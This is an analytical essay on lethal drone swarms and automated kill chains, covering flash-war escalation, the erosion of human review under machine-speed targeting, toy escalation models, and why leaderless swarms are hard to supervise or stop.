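# Lethal drone swarms and machine-speed links between warning, targeting and response: escalation risks and proposed limits

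## From first warning to attack: the steps and which of them are automated

A lethal drone swarm is a group of armed uncrewed vehicles that share information and adjust their actions to one another. Several armed forces are developing swarms and also automating the steps that come before an attack: spotting a possible threat, identifying it, naming a target and choosing a weapon. Military writers call the sequence from detection to strike the kill chain. For most of its history, it moved only as fast as people could read screens and telephone one another, but software can now do much of it in seconds. Analysts worry about combining swarms with this automation because software could assign a target to many weapons before anyone has worked out whether the first warning was true.

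*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a survey of military software, dates decision aids to the 1970s and notes that weapons able to pick their own targets, such as missiles that home in on radars, have existed for decades. A single program now covers more of the chain from warning to attack, and more people depend on it. The leading American example is the Maven Smart System, which came out of a 2017 project to recognise objects in surveillance data. A Pentagon official said that more than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said it has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

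### Eight steps

Armed forces name and divide the steps from warning to attack in different ways. A common American version is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Planners also refer to a joint targeting cycle, and *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), from the Hague think tank HCSS, examines how software affects human judgement in that cycle. Dividing the process into eight steps shows more clearly where people are involved.

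The first step is sensing. Radars, satellites, drones, microphones and intercepted messages produce far more data than analysts can review, so software sorts it first. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a product from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar returns, sound detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. Image-recognition models identify and track vehicles and buildings. The next step, warning, used to come from an operator who noticed something odd and called a superior. Palantir advertises automatic alerts that are sent when the data match a rule the user has set. The rule is therefore written, perhaps weeks earlier, by someone other than the person who receives the alert.

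Classification means deciding what has been detected and which side it belongs to. An analyst doing this by hand looks for a second source. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* (2026), by the monitoring group Airwars with the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, shows how software might do it. It follows a fictional attack that uses kinds of software it describes as already in service. A phone enters a watched area, and software intercepts and translates its text message. Another program draws on the owner's calls, contacts, posts and camera footage to rate how likely he is to belong to the enemy force, on a scale of one to ten. He scores seven, the lowest score the system treats as membership. An analyst who does not speak the dialect then has to confirm or reject the rating.

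That rating already provides most of a target proposal, which sets out what to strike, where and why. Israel's Lavender system produces such proposals for people, and its Gospel system produces them for buildings. Target approval is the step that armed forces most often say they reserve for a person. A commander has to judge whether the target is military, whether the likely harm to civilians is excessive and what precautions are feasible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that these duties fall on the people who use a system, not on the system itself, but accepts that well-designed software may help them reduce civilian harm.

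Assigning a weapon means matching the target to aircraft, munitions, routes and timing. Some of the clearest public figures on the speed of this step come from DASH-2, a 2025 US Air Force experiment in which staff wrote three attack plans in about 16 minutes and software wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude, who gave the figures, said that not all the machine plans would have worked. The faults were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives a more favorable account, reporting that the software was about as accurate as people.

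The next round, DASH-3, went better still. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that machines produced plans in under a minute, and that 97 percent of the plans from the best tools were usable. People took 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were usable. This is weak evidence about the kind of fault Claude had described, because the 97 percent figure covers only the best tools, and the test was a simulation in which weather appeared only when the organisers inserted it by hand.

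During the attack, a pilot usually steers the drone by radio. Ukrainian firms now sell modules that steer it over the last stretch if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) write in *Defining Autonomy* (2026) that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does everything itself, from planning the route to choosing the target. They think Russia's V2U drone has come closest. In the last step, assessment, analysts compare images from before and after the strike to see what it hit, and software can help with this too. Their finding is fed back into the first step and may prompt another strike.

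### Approving an attack and vetoing one

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions which a person must accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the United States categorizes these weapons mainly by the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats the Pentagon's definition as the standard one. Under that definition, a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can override it. The wording that government experts in Geneva have worked out for lethal systems closely follows the Pentagon's definition.

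Soldiers and engineers distinguish a person *in* the loop, who must approve each attack, from a person *on* the loop, who can only stop one. If an officer hesitates, falls asleep or loses the radio link, an attack that needs the officer's approval does not take place, but one that the officer can only veto goes ahead.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons could operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For those weapons, a new order could replace the requirement for human approval with a human veto, without any new hardware. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but that phrase has lacked a clear definition, as Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes. The Senate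 text would define it to include human supervision and a means to intervene or terminate, and a veto could meet both requirements.

CSIS would change the definition of a weapon to include the software that selects targets and directs the drones, because the choice of target happens there. This focus on software seems right, since a decision-support system whose proposals nobody examines works much like an autonomous weapon.

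### Swarms and crowds of drones

Drones form a swarm only if they coordinate with one another. CSIS estimates that Russia used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, but those that fly preset routes without regard to the others are not a swarm. At the front, people coordinate the drones. It takes three to six people to get a single first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through the drone's camera, to its target: the pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who orders the attack. At that ratio, 50 drones would need 150 to 300 people.

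In a swarm, the vehicles do this work among themselves. When one finds a target, others turn towards it, and when defenders shoot one down, another takes over its task. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) expect such networks to overwhelm even modern defences. Lundgren and Wood consider swarming not yet fully mature and list it separately from autonomy in choosing targets. The distinction is useful because a swarm may only search, leaving every attack to a person, while a single missile may choose its own target.

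### Coupling and machine speed

Two steps (warning, targeting or response) are coupled when the output of one triggers the next with no human decision between them, or only a nominal one. Putting many steps into one program, as the Pentagon is doing with Maven, makes coupling easier to add but does not by itself couple them, because a person may still make a decision between the alert and the proposal. In Airwars' story, the translated words "launching soon" automatically trigger an emergency protocol, which is a clear case of coupling. The analyst's confirmation of the score is a less clear case, because a person did decide, but on very little information.

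Errors pass from one linked step to the next. In the AI Now Institute's *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, describes a series of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws, and people who accept the result without corroborating it. If each of four steps is right 95% of the time, the errors are independent, and nobody catches them, the whole chain is right about 81% of the time.

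Machine speed is a pace at which steps follow each other faster than a person can understand and stop them. It depends on the task as much as on the time available, since eight seconds is enough to cancel a test alarm but far too short to judge whether a truck carries rockets. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, observes that delay, limited attention, bureaucratic friction and political oversight used to put natural limits between having a weapon and using it. Some of these limits were wasteful and others were safeguards, and automation removes both. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* concludes that designers may have to hold autonomous systems to human speed, because human input at an earlier stage cannot replace control during the attack.

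### A border incident in minutes and seconds

Suppose a radar on a tense border picks up six small objects crossing at low altitude. The defending army's orders allow a strike on the launch site if a commander approves it. All the figures in the table are illustrative, and only the two for assigning a weapon are based on a real trial, DASH-2.

| Step | People | Software | What people do with the time |
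|---|---|---|---|
| Sense and warn | 3 min | 2 s | Watch several radar sweeps, ask the next station |
| Classify | 6 min | 3 s | Check flight plans, ring the liaison post across the border |
| Propose a target | 8 min | 5 s | Locate the launch site, find out who else is there |
| Approve | 5 min | 5 min (still a person) | Commander and legal adviser read the file |
| Assign a weapon | 16 min | 8 s | Staff compare three plans |
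| Release | 2 min | 2 s | Crew confirm the order |
| Total | 40 min | 5 min 20 s | |

Approval takes five of the 40 minutes, or an eighth of the time, when people carry out every step, but 94 percent of the time when software handles all the others. The commander still has the same authority and the same five minutes. But the other 35 minutes included steps that served as checks even though no regulation listed them as such, like waiting for another sweep or calling across the border, and any of them could have ended the incident. The commander is also now the only visible cause of delay.

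The number of proposals then rises. A team working by hand needs 17 minutes to get from first contact to a proposal, so the commander sees three or four an hour and, at five minutes each, spends at most 20 minutes reviewing them. Software needs ten seconds. If 60 proposals arrive in an hour, reviewing them at the same pace would take five hours. Headquarters could bring in more commanders or let proposals lapse, but it is easiest to cut each review to one minute. A staff officer later points out that the commander accepted 58 of the last 60 proposals, and suggests that high-confidence cases go ahead unless the commander objects within 15 seconds. Each change seems sensible to the people who make it, but nobody can read a file in 15 seconds. Human review has ended without an order to end it, although an officer is still at the desk.

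This outcome is not inevitable. If 40 minutes are available and software finishes its part in 20 seconds, the commander would have more than 39 minutes to think. Much depends on what armed forces want the saved time for. According to the ICRC, one of their aims is to shorten the time between identifying a target and acting against it.

### Where the shortage of time comes from

Some of the time pressure in such an incident is inherent in the threat. If the six objects are attack drones flying at 50 metres a second towards a barracks 30 kilometres away, the defenders have ten minutes, and no regulation can extend that. This inherent time pressure is the best argument for letting machines fire at incoming weapons, as missile-interception systems have done for decades.

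Induced time pressure is a shortage of time that arises because people are expected to keep up with the output of machines. The one-minute review in the border incident is an example, because the queue shortened it and the launch site would still have been there after five minutes. If the crew would have driven off by then, some of the pressure was inherent. In DASH-2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 options for roughly 20 problems in one hour, according to the U.S. Air Force. At ten seconds an option, one person would need almost 17 hours to look through one company's output. Staff would consider only the few options at the top of the list, so the ranking software would already have ruled out most of them. Wood and colleagues expect that officers may come to see the human as a "temporal bottleneck". Critics gave a similar warning about the checking of targets at a Washington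 hearing in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

More staff or a slower queue can relieve induced pressure, but only earlier detection, better protection or a faster response can relieve inherent pressure. The two are hard to tell apart during an incident. Airwars' analyst has three minutes because the threat counts as imminent, so the pressure looks inherent, but the threat was judged imminent from a machine translation that nobody on shift could check.

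### Three views

Analysts disagree about where this leads. Some hold that automated forces reacting to each other can start or widen a war before leaders can step in, a danger known as "flash war" after the stock market "flash crash" of 2010. Others are more concerned about the swarm itself and doubt that anyone can keep one under human control, whoever the enemy is. Defenders of the technology reply that short warning times and the enemy's numbers leave little choice, and that testing, design and limits on use can make it safe. Evidence can settle part of this disagreement, because it bears on whether people can check targets as fast as machines propose them, whether automated opponents escalate, and whether software in nuclear warning would give leaders more time or less.

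## The view that automated forces reacting to each other can start or widen a war

Two automated forces could each work as designed and still push each other into a war. Supporters of the flash-war argument worry about how the forces react to each other, so giving either side better radar or more accurate missiles would not resolve their concern.

Much of the argument goes back to Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) started with a single weapon that misidentifies its targets. Unless a person has to approve each shot, it can keep firing at the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and every other weapon with the same software may be doing the same. Scharre also drew on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex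 systems will fail sooner or later if trouble in one part spreads quickly to the next. He added that in war an enemy is trying to make the system fail, whereas everyone in a nuclear power station wants it to run safely.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer reach a similar conclusion from Cold War strategy. They borrow a 1985 test from the US Office of Technology Assessment, under which a weapon is destabilising if, in a crisis, it adds significantly to the incentives for a nuclear attack, particularly a quick one made before there is time to collect reliable information. They extend this reasoning to swarms with conventional warheads and conclude that states should ban autonomous weapons. Scharre shares their diagnosis but considers a ban unrealistic.

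Scharre has since widened his scenario from one faulty weapon to a whole front. In October 2025 he described a "battlefield singularity" to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, a tipping point after which combat runs at machine speed. Thousands of drones on each side would find targets and react to one another. Commanders could change the general instructions but not intervene in a fight already under way. He expects this to take decades. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), also by Scharre, explains why armies might reach that point even if their officers would rather not. A large swarm overwhelms human defenders, the defenders automate in response, and eventually nobody can supervise everything the machines are doing.

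Rajan and Badman (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, also list unanticipated escalation among the new risks of AI-powered weapons, and a RAND commentary (2020) predicted that such weapons would make future confrontations between the United States and Russia less stable. But nobody has yet seen a flash war, and repeating the argument does not make it more likely to be true. The argument rests on five mechanisms, some much stronger than others. Altmann and Sauer say the escalation they describe would not occur against an enemy without such weapons.

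### Rules that have never met

Armies keep their combat software secret because, as Scharre notes, an opponent who can predict a machine's behaviour can exploit it. Engineers on each side can therefore test their software only against a guess at the enemy's, and the two real programs first interact in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer conclude that nobody could test or train for an encounter between two fully autonomous swarms, and that its outcome would be unpredictable. The roboticist Noel Sharkey writes in the Scientific American article *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* that no one can know what would happen.

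Both articles use the same civilian example. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used software to price an out-of-print biology book that usually sold for about $50. Whenever one program raised its price, the other did too, and the book reached $23.7 million before anyone noticed. Neither pricing rule was strange on its own, but each seller knew only one of them. Anyone who knew both could have worked out the result with a pocket calculator.

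Even allies, who can compare their settings, have trouble aligning their rules. Kreps (2025) reports in *AI on the Frontline* that NATO members apply different confidence thresholds and operating rules to their AI systems. If two allied teams received the same sensor feed, one might fire at once while the other waited for a person to review it.

An army can test its software against hundreds of imagined opponents and would probably catch some of the worst interactions that way, so Altmann and Sauer go a little too far when they rule out testing altogether. But the army cannot find out whether its real opponent is among those it imagined. Human armies have also always met the enemy's secret plans for the first time in war, but people who are surprised can stop and ask what is going on. Scharre objects that automation cannot step outside its instructions.

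### An accident that looks like an order

When swarms face each other at close range, software has to decide quickly whether an attack has begun. Altmann and Sauer give three examples of what could mislead it: sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden move by the other side, and a simple malfunction. A program with a rule for answering attacks would respond to any of these, where a person might find it odd and wait.

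In Scharre's most worrying case, a weapon could start hostilities without malfunctioning. He compares two weapons that hunt radars. The Harpy, a munition that can circle for more than two and a half hours before diving into a radar, cannot return, so whoever launches it has already decided to use force. The other weapon, an armed drone, can return to base, so a commander can send it on patrol before any war has started. If the drone selects its own targets, the commander may also have handed over the decision to start hostilities. The drone might correctly identify an enemy radar, which would be a legitimate target in wartime, and destroy it when nobody intended to fight.

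Shared software makes it harder for the other side to recognise an accident. Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of people would make the same mistake in the same way, but machines that share software, data or messages can do so all at once, which is called a correlated error. A single stray missile looks like an accident, but if a fault causes 40 launchers to fire in the same second, the other side will reasonably assume that someone ordered a coordinated attack, and the government that owns the launchers will have trouble proving that nobody did.

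Sharkey imagines this happening on Russia's border with Europe in 2040. A sensor glitch leads a Russian robot tank to shoot down an airliner, and the other tanks, unable to detect that it was an accident, advance. NATO's autonomous weapons respond in less than ten seconds, and within three minutes hundreds of jets are fighting over European and Russian cities. These times are fictional and rest only on the assumption that every machine on both sides reacts to the first shot as if it were an order.

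### The cost of waiting

If waiting for confirmation means losing the swarm, its safest rule is to shoot first. Altmann and Sauer call this a "use-them-or-lose-them" situation, in which software has a split second to evade or counterattack. They also see a slower pressure towards planned attacks. Swarms risk few soldiers' lives, may cost little, and can strike from many directions at once, so the side that attacks first has an advantage. Altmann and Sauer accept that none of these factors would be new by itself.

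This mechanism looks weaker than the others because a commander can accept losing cheap, disposable drones more easily than other equipment. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge the argument by supporters of autonomous weapons that a machine without an instinct for self-preservation could hold its fire longer than a frightened soldier. The pressure to fire becomes serious mainly when the swarm protects something hard to replace, such as an air base or a warship.

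Evidence from Ukraine also gives the argument little support. Scharre told Rodriguez that drones seem to have made the front lines more static, because each side can see the other gathering for an assault. Those drones do not form swarms, and swarms might still restore the advantage of striking first, but that is a guess. Scharre also raised a different danger, that both sides may expect to win because governments can count each other's ships and aircraft but cannot easily tell whose swarm software is better. He thought AI could make war either more or less likely.

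### Conventional attacks near nuclear systems

Swarms could also widen a war by damaging equipment that a nuclear-armed state relies on. Altmann and Sauer mention antennas, sensors, air intakes and command systems, and expect autonomous weapons to create new ways to threaten submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A very small drone carries a few hundred grams at most, too little to threaten a missile silo but perhaps enough to wreck an antenna. The attacker may not intend to disarm anyone, but the possibility of such an attack would make nuclear-armed opponents more nervous. Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* makes a similar point about small, stealthy swarms.

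Altmann and Sauer treat this as an older problem. Precision weapons had already blurred the line between conventional and nuclear war in the 1990s, and the preamble of New START, a US-Russian arms treaty, acknowledged that conventionally armed long-range missiles affect stability. The danger also exists without machine speed. If people slowly and deliberately steer drones into a radar that gives warning of nuclear attack, its owner will be just as alarmed. Automation adds the risk that software might choose that radar as an ordinary air-defence target before any officer has had the chance to ask what else it is for.

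### No time to show restraint

In a crisis, governments also communicate by holding back. An essay in War on the Rocks applies the work of Thomas Schelling, who studied how nuclear-armed states bargain by manipulating the risk of war, and how this can start a war by accident. This bargaining takes time, since one side has to hold back and the other has to notice. If replies come every ten seconds, a government that holds its fire for a minute skips six replies, and the enemy's software may record that a target has stopped shooting without recognizing the pause as a signal.

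Regulators can halt trading when a stock market is falling, and they tried to make this easier after the 2010 flash crash. But war, Scharre writes, has no arbiter to call "time out". Nine years later he told Rodriguez that nobody had a good answer to how to end a war fought at superhuman speed. Altmann concludes that "slow is good" when events threaten to get out of hand.

Domestic politics could make escalation even harder to stop. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which leaders who want to look tough write red lines directly into the software of their drone fleets. Each violation triggers an excessive response that crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and leaders who try to reverse the process look weak to their own voters. The scenario offers a plausible reason for governments to choose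 aggressive settings in peacetime, when these seem harmless, but it is not evidence that such an escalation will happen.

### A toy model of the exchange

Such an exchange could grow quickly. Suppose each side answers every attack it perceives with an attack *r* times as large. If each reply takes *c* seconds and people step in after *T* seconds, there is time for *n* = *T*/*c* replies, and the last is *r*ⁿ times the size of the first incident.

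With *r* = 1.2, a reply every ten seconds and three minutes before people step in, there are 18 replies. The last is about 27 times the size of the first incident (1.2¹⁸). If that incident was a stray salvo of two drones, the final salvo contains 53, and the two sides have launched about 310 in total. The salvos double in size roughly every 38 seconds, so about two-thirds of the growth comes in the last minute. With *r* = 0.8, the 18th reply would be 2 percent of the size of the first incident, so the fighting would have died out.

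Even if neither government wants escalation, *r* can be greater than 1. For example, both armies might program their software to match the number of incoming drones exactly. If their sensors overcount those drones by a fifth, *r* is 1.2.

The two sides may also use different ratios. The exchange then grows if the product of the two ratios is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If one side multiplies by 1.2 and the other by 0.8, the exchange shrinks by 4 percent with every two replies. One army could therefore stop the growth without the enemy's agreement, by always answering with less than it received. This restraint would put it at a disadvantage if the attack turned out to be real, and the army would not know how much restraint was enough because the enemy's ratio is secret.

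The table changes one term at a time. Sizes are relative to the original first incident.

| Change | Replies in three minutes, or before people step in | Size of the last reply |
|---|---|---|
| None (*r* = 1.2, ten-second cycle, three minutes) | 18 | 27 |
| First incident is half as large | 18 | 13 |
| *r* falls to 1.1 | 18 | 6 |
| People step in after 90 seconds | 9 | 5 |
| Each cycle takes 20 seconds | 9 | 5 |
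| A person approves each reply, so a cycle takes one minute | 3 | 1.7 |
| *r* falls to 0.8 | 18 | 0.02 |

Halving the size of the first incident only halves the final salvo. Halving the time before people step in, or doubling the length of each cycle, cuts the salvo to about a fifth, because the exchange then multiplies fewer times. Requiring human approval reduces it even more, provided that the person really spends the minute thinking. Sharkey, citing psychological research, says that people who think for less than a minute tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress their doubts. Scharre thinks that for many purposes a person could authorise each target without much delay, as long as communications work.

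Scharre lists factors that determine the damage from a failing weapon, including the time before anyone can correct it and the speed at which it attacks, which correspond to *T* and *c*. He also includes the depth of its magazine, which the formula leaves out. If each side had 100 drones within reach, both would run out shortly before the three minutes were up. That would end the exchange, but only after an incident involving two drones had grown into a battle in which the two sides launched about 200.

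The model also ignores drones that the other side shoots down and keeps *r* constant, although a real force would probably change its behaviour as its losses mounted. The bigger problem is that the flash-war argument depends on *r* being above 1, and nobody has measured *r* for any pair of real forces. War games provide some indirect evidence.

### Fast decisions and slow weapons

The ten-second cycle assumes that weapons arrive almost as soon as software orders them to attack. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers only 500 metres in ten seconds. That might be realistic for two swarms on opposite banks of a river, but many opposing forces are much farther apart. The same drone needs five minutes to fly 15 kilometres, which would lengthen each cycle to five minutes and ten seconds. If people intervened after three minutes, the first reply would still be in the air. The 18 replies that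 took three minutes would instead take 93 minutes, giving ministers time to telephone each other.

Sharkey's scenario has the same difficulty. His tanks are fast approaching Helsinki 22 minutes after the airliner goes down. Helsinki is more than 150 kilometres from the Russian border, and even at 100 kilometres an hour a tank would cover only 37 kilometres in that time. The comparison with markets has a similar weakness, because a price can rise to $23.7 million without any physical movement. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that a flash war could erupt even more rapidly than a flash crash because battlefields are less structured than markets, but weapons need time to fly and reload.

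A reader made this objection in the discussion of *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI* (Ruhl, 2022), which analyses what philanthropists could do about these risks. The reader distinguished the speed of decisions from the speed of weapons, and expected flash wars where the speed of decisions limits the pace of fighting, for instance at short range, in cyberspace or with directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Where the weapons are slow, an army gains little by deciding in seconds, because it can usually wait for more sensor data and still respond in time.

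The objection is a good one if each side waits for weapons to land before replying. If each side instead replies as soon as it detects a launch, the cycle is ten seconds again, whatever the distance, and after three minutes all 18 replies are in the air and none has landed. People who step in at that point have a little over two minutes to call back the first one, if it can still receive and carry out the order. Scharre warns that it may be impossible to recall Harpies after launch. How much protection flight time gives therefore depends on what triggers a reply and on whether operators can turn a weapon back.

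An army might reply to a launch because it fears losing its drones on the ground. It would be safer to send the drones up to circle until it knows more, but a hundred drones taking off look much the same on the enemy's radar whether they are going to circle or attack.

Christian Ruhl accepted the distinction between decision speed and weapon speed and agreed that physics limits how fast a war can go, but replied that a fast exchange could still make a slower war more likely. In his example, a flash war in cyberspace unintentionally intrudes on part of a nuclear command system, and the other government mistakes this for preparation for a first strike.

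Cyberspace is the most plausible setting for such an exchange, because code has no flight time and can copy itself at no cost. Scharre also thinks logistics limit physical war, and he expects AI to spread fastest, and most dangerously, in cyber operations. His 2026 article cites NotPetya, a Russian computer worm that spread far beyond its Ukrainian targets in 2017 and caused $10 billion in damage. The worm shows that an attack can escape its intended limits, but it is much weaker evidence for Ruhl's example, because it was a single release of malware rather than a series of automated replies, and no government went to war over it.

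If Ruhl is right, the leaders who decide on the slower war would have time to think, but they might be badly wrong about what happened in the first few minutes. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history about this problem. In it, US and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange in the western Pacific, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. Afterwards, not even the leaders who made the decision are completely sure what caused the war.

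Better records would help with part of this. Kreps wants every AI-assisted recommendation to include a timestamp, the software version and the supporting evidence, so that investigators can reconstruct a decision later. A government with such records could learn what its own machines had done, perhaps in time to act on it. It would still have to guess what the enemy's machines had done, and the enemy might not believe any records the government shared.

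## The view that swarms cannot be kept under human control

Some analysts doubt that, after a clash between automated forces, even the officer in charge of a swarm could tell the government what its own drones had done.

Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, reviewed the engineering research and found that operators mostly influence a swarm indirectly, often without knowing what a command will do. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, covered much of the same ground for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. They were less pessimistic, arguing that people may lose control of some swarms but that this is not inevitable. Both studies appeared before swarms were reported in combat, and Verbruggen thought military swarms were still a few decades away. Ukrainian units were using small swarms by 2025, so that forecast has held up less well than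 the findings about engineering problems.

### How drones share out the work

An officer controlling one armed drone can watch its camera feed and turn the drone back. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider direct control of each drone both impossible and counterproductive when there are a hundred. The officer instead gives an order to the group, and software turns it into a task for each drone. What the officer can see and how hard it is to stop an attack depend on how the software does this.

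In the simplest arrangement, one machine in the group, the central controller, receives the order and tells the others what to do. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare it to air traffic control. The officer can read a single list of tasks and needs to send only one order to stop. But an enemy who destroys the controller can cripple the whole group, unless another drone can take over. Some designs add lead vehicles, each with its own squad. Orders then take longer to get through as the group grows, and one squad may still be attacking after another has received the order to stop.

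Other swarms have no leader. The drones may vote by sharing what they have detected and settling on a common answer. They may also bid for tasks by reporting how well placed they are, and the best-placed drone gets the job. The officer can see the result, but Verbruggen notes that people cannot easily follow the exchanges that lead to it. Calling back a single drone may also achieve very little, because software that replaces drones shot down by the enemy might replace that one too. The officer would have to cancel the task and make sure that every drone gets the message.

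In another leaderless design, all the drones use the same scoring rule and pick whichever action scores best. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of a rule that scores actions by how well they minimise damage to a ship under attack by small boats. The officer then controls the swarm mainly by choosing what to score.

In some swarms, each drone follows simple local rules and reacts to its neighbours, as a starling does in a flock, instead of being allocated a task. Such a swarm needs little or no radio traffic, so it is hard to disrupt, but the officer has no task list to read and no group decision to overrule. Engineers know what each drone can do, yet Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call it "incredibly difficult" to predict what the group will do. The ICRC wants states to prohibit some autonomous weapons partly because their effects are unpredictable.

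Real systems are likely to mix these methods. A swarm might follow a leader to an area and then vote on what it has found there. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compared the main designs and concluded that none is at once predictable, fast, resilient and easy to influence. An army that expects the enemy to jam its radios has good reason to choose a leaderless design, which is the hardest kind to supervise.

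The claim that nobody can control a swarm depends partly on how "swarm" is defined. Verbruggen reports that many roboticists don't count centrally controlled groups as swarms. The manager of CODE, an American research programme, didn't consider it a swarm either. Its uncrewed vehicles recommended actions to a supervisor, who could approve them, reject them or ask for more data. If "swarm" covers only leaderless groups, the claim excludes the systems that are easiest to control.

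### Why a group is harder to supervise than one weapon

Engineers can check that each drone in a swarm meets its specification. According to Verbruggen, this does not tell them how the group will behave, which comes from how the drones interact with each other and with their surroundings. Programmers usually adjust the rules by trial and error until the group does what they want. They have trouble reproducing failures, partly because they build some randomness into the drones so that they don't all make the same move at once. Most of this testing took place in simulations or laboratories, without the wind, dust and poor reception that cause much of the unpredictability. Verbruggen adds that verifying a swarm is not fundamentally impossible and that researchers are working on it.

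Supervision also gets harder as the number of drones grows. If each drone can be searching, following something or attacking, three drones can be in 27 different combinations of states, ten drones in about 59,000, and 100 drones in a 48-digit number of them. The operator doesn't need to know every combination, just as a general doesn't need to know what every soldier is doing. But the operator has to rely on a screen, whereas a general has lieutenants who will call when something looks odd.

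Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of research on people working with drone swarms in disaster relief, points out that software filters, merges and ranks the information before it reaches the operator's screen. Engineers are also working on systems that estimate the operator's workload and take over some tasks when it gets too high. Such a system would help a tired operator find survivors after an earthquake. In an attack, it could leave the operator with the fewest decisions during the busiest moments.

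An operator can also do harm by intervening. Verbruggen describes an operator who orders a partly broken-up swarm to regroup, sees no immediate result and repeats the order, which may break the swarm up further. Researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for the finding that an operator sometimes gets better results by waiting, though few officers will find it easy to wait if the swarm seems to be heading for the wrong building.

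This finding seems to cast more doubt on redirecting a swarm than on stopping it. The effect of an order to regroup depends on where each drone is and what it is doing. An order to cease attacking can require the same action from every drone in any situation, so engineers should find it easier to design and test. However, Verbruggen cites researchers who think it might be difficult to abort a mission once a swarm behaves dangerously. Whether the swarm can be stopped then depends largely on whether the drones receive the order.

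If the radio link fails, a swarm may split into groups that have lost contact with each other and with the operator, and an order to stop might reach only some of them. The rest would follow a preset rule, such as returning to base, circling or carrying on. An officer whose only control is a veto could no longer use it on them. Armies want autonomy partly because they expect jamming, so their swarms have to be ready for a lost link.

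Operators do have some ways to steer. Verbruggen lists four:

- switching between prepared behaviours
- changing the settings of the software
- taking over one drone so that the others respond to it
- placing virtual markers that attract or repel the drones

Verbruggen expected prepared behaviours, collected in "playbooks", to be the most common method of controlling swarms on the battlefield. They are fairly predictable, but they reflect the intentions of the people who wrote them rather than those of the officer who uses them. She sees a similar difference between two American air defence systems. Commanders of Aegis ships write rules for each mission, whereas Patriot crews choose from ready-made modes.

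Limits on area and time are a cruder method, but they don't require anyone to predict what each drone will do. When the US Air Force began to test Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. None existed, because the drones worked out their paths in flight. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that the planners had to learn to think of a box the swarm could fly in. Such a box limits where a mistake can happen but doesn't protect the people who live inside it.

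An opponent has even less information about a swarm than its operator does. Verbruggen warns that an opponent probably cannot tell whether a swarm is armed or only taking pictures, and might treat an unarmed one that strays across a border as an attack. This adds to the flash-war argument another way that an accident could be mistaken for a deliberate act.

If something goes wrong, the operator is likely to get the blame, as the person closest to the system. Longo uses the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Verbruggen thinks people must remain accountable for what a swarm does, but asks whether it is fair to put that burden on an operator who is struggling to control it.

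### One mistake made a hundred times

Suppose each of 100 drones examines a different civilian object and has a 2 percent chance of mistaking it for a target. On average, two drones will be wrong. If the mistakes are independent, for example because dirt has got onto individual lenses, ten or more will occur in only about one attack in 29,000. But if all the drones share the fault that causes the mistake, the average is still two, but there is a 2 percent chance that all 100 are wrong and a 98 percent chance that none is.

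Real swarms probably fall between these extremes. The middle row of the table shows the result if a tenth of the risk comes from a common fault, which has a 1 in 500 chance of misleading every drone, and the rest is independent.

| How the drones' mistakes are related | Average number of mistakes | No mistakes | Ten or more | All 100 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2 | 13% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
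| One-tenth of the risk shared | 2 | 16% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Fully shared | 2 | 98% | 2% | 2% |

Even a small shared risk therefore dominates the worst case, and it is easy to miss in testing. If mistakes are fully shared, ten trials have an 82 percent chance of producing none, while a swarm with independent mistakes would make about 20. A buyer comparing these results would probably choose the swarm with shared mistakes, even though its drones can all be wrong at once.

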